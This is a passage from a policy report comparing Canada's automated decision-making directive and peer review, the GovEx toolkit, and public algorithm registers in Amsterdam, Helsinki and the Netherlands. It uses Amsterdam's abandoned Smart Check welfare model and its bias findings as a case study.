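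The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out its proposed remedy. Before launch, a senior official would approve a summary of how the system met the requirements and send it to the secretariat, which would monitor how departments carried out the policy. Departments would also record complaints and cases where staff overruled the system, and use both to correct problems. Notices would become compulsory even at Level I.

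Other proposed changes would loosen the directive instead. The draft dropped the duty to release government-owned source code. It also dropped the section on consequences, which let the Treasury Board respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The Act would remain in force without that section, but the directive would look less like a rule backed by penalties.

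*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat page on the review's progress, gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date. More recent versions of the official guides refer to renumbered sections and reflect at least some of the draft. For instance, departments must now approve each update to a published assessment, and expert reviewers check the questionnaire as well as the system.

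The government has responded to weak compliance with more checks and some looser requirements. To encourage compliance, the Treasury Board has been making the questionnaire easier to use, adapting it to generative AI and allowing more flexibility for low-impact systems, according to the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency. A shorter form for trivial systems is reasonable if someone can identify which systems are trivial.

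Canada's preference for encouragement is common. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that most countries have bodies to oversee or advise on government AI, but that these bodies focus on guidance rather than enforcement.

Some critics worry more about the services than about paperwork. Policy Options' *Carney's AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cites immigration errors and breakdowns in social assistance as examples of what can go wrong without human judgment. If the critics are right, the boundary between Levels II and III is important, because the 2023 text requires a human decision only from Level III up.

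### A duty is not the same as outside review

A department that is required to fill in the form and publish it will still be biased in assessing itself unless an outsider checks the answers. A government can have the requirement without the outside review, or the review without the requirement. A city could choose to use the GovEx toolkit and send its worksheet to a university for criticism, while a national government could require every department to assess itself without ever reading the results.

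Canada combines the duty with a moderate amount of outside review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to check the department's answers against the evidence and confirm the level before going further. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. Neither part of the GovEx toolkit requires anything like this direct test of the self-assessment.

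Canada's reviewers are less independent than AI Now's researchers would have been. The department chooses them, may pay them, and decides whether their conflicts of interest are manageable. They can come from elsewhere in the federal government or from a contracted vendor. The guide recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work, but departments don't have to follow this advice. Reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's outputs. The department can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons, and if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, it can publish a summary it writes in consultation with them.

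Even so, a named expert with at least five years' experience is likely to catch errors that a project team would miss or prefer to ignore. The larger weakness is that Level I requires no expert review, so a department that underestimates its risks badly enough avoids the people who would have noticed. The secretariat could close much of this gap at little cost by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to outside experts each year.

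## How does it compare with the algorithm registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki?

A department can complete the GovEx toolkit without telling residents that it has an algorithm. Amsterdam and Helsinki instead started by informing the public. In September 2020 they launched registers of their AI systems, thought to be the first of their kind (Wray, *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*, 2020). Saidot, a Finnish company that helps public agencies explain their use of AI, developed both registers.

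An entry in either register is supposed to tell residents what a system is for, what data it uses, how it works, how people oversee it, what risks the city has considered and whom to contact. The first entries were mostly uncontroversial. The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* lists four chatbots and a library stock system in Helsinki. Amsterdam began with parking control, a tool that sorts residents' reports of problems in public spaces, and a model that estimates the chance that someone is letting a holiday home illegally.

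That made five entries in Helsinki and three in Amsterdam. Amsterdam had 69 on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Those entries are now in the Dutch national register, which absorbed the city's register in January 2025. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, counted 66 Amsterdam entries. Of these, 46 were for systems in use, 11 for systems in development and nine for systems the city had abandoned.

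Amsterdam's staff edit their entries. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page shows changes to the parking entry in September 2025, for example. Helsinki is harder to judge. The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* describes the register as constantly updated and covering every AI system the city uses. Neither that page nor the city's *Get to know AI Register*, which invites residents to send feedback, gives a total. Without a current count, the claim to completeness is difficult to check.

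### The entry for Smart Check

One of Amsterdam's abandoned systems is Smart Check, a model that helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. Its entry in the Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* (an automatic translation of a Dutch term for "worth investigating"), is fairly detailed.

The city says it wanted to investigate fewer people who were entitled to benefits while still preventing incorrect payments. The model used 15 data points from records of applicants' addresses, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, and labelled each application as worth investigating or not. One employee then checked the label, a second carried out any investigation, and a third made the final decision. The city names the assessments it completed, links to the one on data protection and gives an email address for questions.

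The section on technical design is much weaker. The city mostly repeats its earlier claims that Smart Check was fairer and more effective than the existing process. The section does not name the type of model or explain how it turns 15 data points into a label.

The entry is also misleading about what happened. It lists Smart Check as "out of use", with an end date of September 2023. Although the entry was last changed in September 2025, it still describes the pilot's results as yet to come. It also still states that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. A resident reading it could learn that the city had stopped using Smart Check, but not that the pilot had found bias.

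### What the pilot found

In June 2025, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation that gave a fuller account. MIT Technology Review's article, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), says the city tried hard to avoid repeating earlier Dutch scandals. Its team chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace. They excluded gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid data such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

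The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment. The city went ahead despite the council's argument that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The team had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could reproduce the prejudices of the people who had conducted them. To test for this, the city chose to define fairness by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because an unnecessary investigation could be distressing and delay a payment.

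Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much depended on that choice. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to face a needless investigation. But among the people it flagged, 40 per cent of the Dutch applicants had been flagged wrongly, compared with 33 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants. The model was therefore biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and against Dutch applicants by the second. If the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, correcting one gap tends to widen another.

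The city tried to correct the first gap by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. On the test data, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. The change also widened a gap that the city had not looked for, between full-time parents and other applicants.

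In the pilot, nearly 1,600 real applications went through the model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed investigation.

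Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but it might not have removed the new bias.

Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later told councillors that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city dropped the project altogether in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city estimated that it had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

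Stopping was reasonable, since the model had failed at both of its main aims, but it did not make the system fair. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the team had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times when the investigation appeared.

The live pilot was the safeguard that exposed the problem, because the city measured both bias and accuracy on real applications. In an earlier bias test, the city had found the faults in the first version, but the second version passed. The Participation Council had warned of discrimination, but it had no figures from live use and no power to stop the project.

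There is no sign that the register played any part. The city submitted Smart Check to it in spring 2023, after about four years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project that March, when officials had planned to begin the pilot. She felt that councillors were "being informed" rather than asked. The journalists got the code and documents through a public records request. The city then ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing, and the results revealed far more than the register entry did.

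### What the toolkit and a register can each do

If the hypothetical fire department put its building-ranking model in a register, a tenant could find out that the model existed, see which records it used and write to the person in charge of it. A reporter could ask why the neighbouring city did not use one. Neither could do this if the department completed the GovEx worksheet but did not publish it.

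But the department could write an adequate register entry without asking whether thirty years of inspection records were biased. The toolkit makes staff discuss that question, and they can do so before they sign a contract. A register can also include planned systems, as Amsterdam's does, but publishing a description does not by itself make anyone reconsider the plan.

A city could easily combine the two by publishing its completed worksheet with the register entry. Residents could then see which risks staff had found and what they had promised to do about them. As the Smart Check entry shows, the city would also have to publish what happened next, because a favourable assessment from before a pilot is of little use to someone reading it two years after the pilot failed.

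### Floridi, Cath and Jansen

The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers within a month of their launch. He thought they helped people see AI as an ordinary public service, and that cities could easily add more systems to them. He also argued that a register could improve officials' behaviour even if nobody read it, because officials would know that somebody might. A manager who has to describe a system in public may be less willing to buy one that is hard to defend.

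This effect is plausible but hard to observe, since a system that a manager decides not to buy never appears in the register. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights and ethics team, says in Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026) that openness pushes an organisation to stay critical of itself. She knows the city's practice well, but she is also defending her own programme. The effect would not have helped with Smart Check, because the team believed it had built something fair and was happy to publish it.

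In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) replied to Floridi that he had romanticised a small, voluntary list. Neither register then covered welfare or law enforcement, where algorithms had done some of the worst damage. A Dutch government had just resigned because the tax office had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam's register also left out systems that other bodies ran in the city, such as the police's facial recognition trials and commercial scanning vehicles. During 2021 the city removed two entries from the register's homepage without a clear explanation, including one for a camera system that monitored social distancing.

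Cath and Jansen doubted that the most sensitive systems would ever appear. Amsterdam has since listed Smart Check, which proves them partly wrong. It also lists a programme for young people at risk of offending, which once used a model called ProKid+ to predict who might commit a crime. But Bagchi found that this entry does not make clear what kind of algorithm the programme uses, so Cath and Jansen's worry about missing information still applies to listed systems.

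Their more basic objection was that registration usually comes after a city has decided to use a system, so it does not address whether the city should use it. The register also does not oblige the city to change anything when someone objects, though a welfare applicant who reads about Smart Check can send an email. The Participation Council did ask whether the city should use the model at all, well before the model appeared in the register, but the city overruled the council, and better disclosure would not have changed that.

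Amsterdam's officials accept much of this criticism. Cath and Jansen found that the staff they spoke to already knew the register's limits. In the Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city's executive rejected a ban on algorithms but agreed with its court of audit that the register needed more and better entries. It also promised to approve high-risk algorithms itself and to look for ways to tell people individually when an algorithm plays a role in a decision about them, which could matter more to a benefit applicant than any improvement to the register.

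### Few residents have heard of them

In May 2023 Amsterdam surveyed residents about its use of algorithms. Of the 99 who responded, 94 per cent had never heard of the city's algorithm register, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*. They belonged to an existing survey panel and had chosen to answer, so awareness in the wider city may have been lower. After reading a short explanation, 39 per cent said they would use the register and 45 per cent were unsure. But 90 per cent wanted to be able to contest a decision made with an algorithm.

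One resident pointed out that the register would be useful only to someone who already knew an algorithm had been involved. The survey did not ask about this directly, but it is probably the biggest practical obstacle, since people do not normally browse a government database to find out why they received a letter.

Professional users have more reason to consult the registers. Bagchi used the national register to study the ten largest Dutch cities, but found it too incomplete to rely on alone and also used press reports and information requests. Eight of the ten cities missed the legal deadline for answering those requests, so even an incomplete register is useful because it is available at once. Councillors have also taken an interest. A 2023 motion in Almere called for a register like those of Amsterdam and Helsinki, but it failed because the city's executive preferred to join the national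 one.

### The Dutch national register

The Dutch government launched its national register in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study for the interior ministry, drew on interviews with 50 actual and potential users. More than half thought the site worked well, but blank and badly completed fields annoyed people and made them doubt the rest of the information. The search function was also unreliable, returning nothing for the Dutch word for "parking" but finding results for a shortened form of it.

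By June 2026 the register had 1,450 entries and 513 organisations had joined it, though many of the municipalities among them had not yet published anything. That is impressive growth for a voluntary scheme. The number of entries doesn't show how many algorithms are missing, but the best available comparison suggests that many are. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Onderzoeksplan algoritmes* (2025) cites research by the Open State Foundation, a Dutch transparency group, which found in 2024 that government gave some insight into only 2 per cent of its algorithmic decision-making.

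Bagchi's study identifies some of the gaps. Rotterdam had 18 entries, although its own court of audit had identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms. Breda had none, although journalists had revealed in 2024 that it used dragnet methods to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods, that this led to intrusive home visits, and that the city knew it had no legal basis for them. Because cities disagreed about what belonged in the register, only some listed parking control, though nearly all used it. By June 2026 Rotterdam had 28 entries and Breda had two.

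Members of parliament have complained about the same weaknesses. In a motion recorded by the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house, they objected that the register was not binding and exempted algorithms used in law enforcement. In another, put to the Tweede Kamer in February 2025, they called it very sparsely filled. Bagchi wants the government to make registration compulsory and cities to publish their impact assessments. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, told Digital Government that registration is "just the starting point" and that the real work is the discussion of risks and safeguards. GovEx's toolkit was designed for that discussion.

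### Public lists in North America

Canada's federal AI register is the closest North American equivalent to the Dutch one, but the public learns much less from a short entry than from a completed assessment of the kind Canada's directive requires.

Local governments have also moved toward public registers. A task force hosted by the University of Pittsburgh recommended a public registry of algorithms. It is unclear whether its report cites the GovEx toolkit. San José publishes a register and helped found the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that shares model policies and contract documents, including a fact sheet on which vendors describe their AI products. City staff need that information to write a register entry or complete GovEx's worksheet, and they often cannot get it any other way.

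A San Francisco ordinance passed in 2024 requires the city to publish an inventory of the AI its departments use. DataSF had helped write the toolkit six years earlier, but there is no known evidence of a connection between the toolkit and the ordinance.
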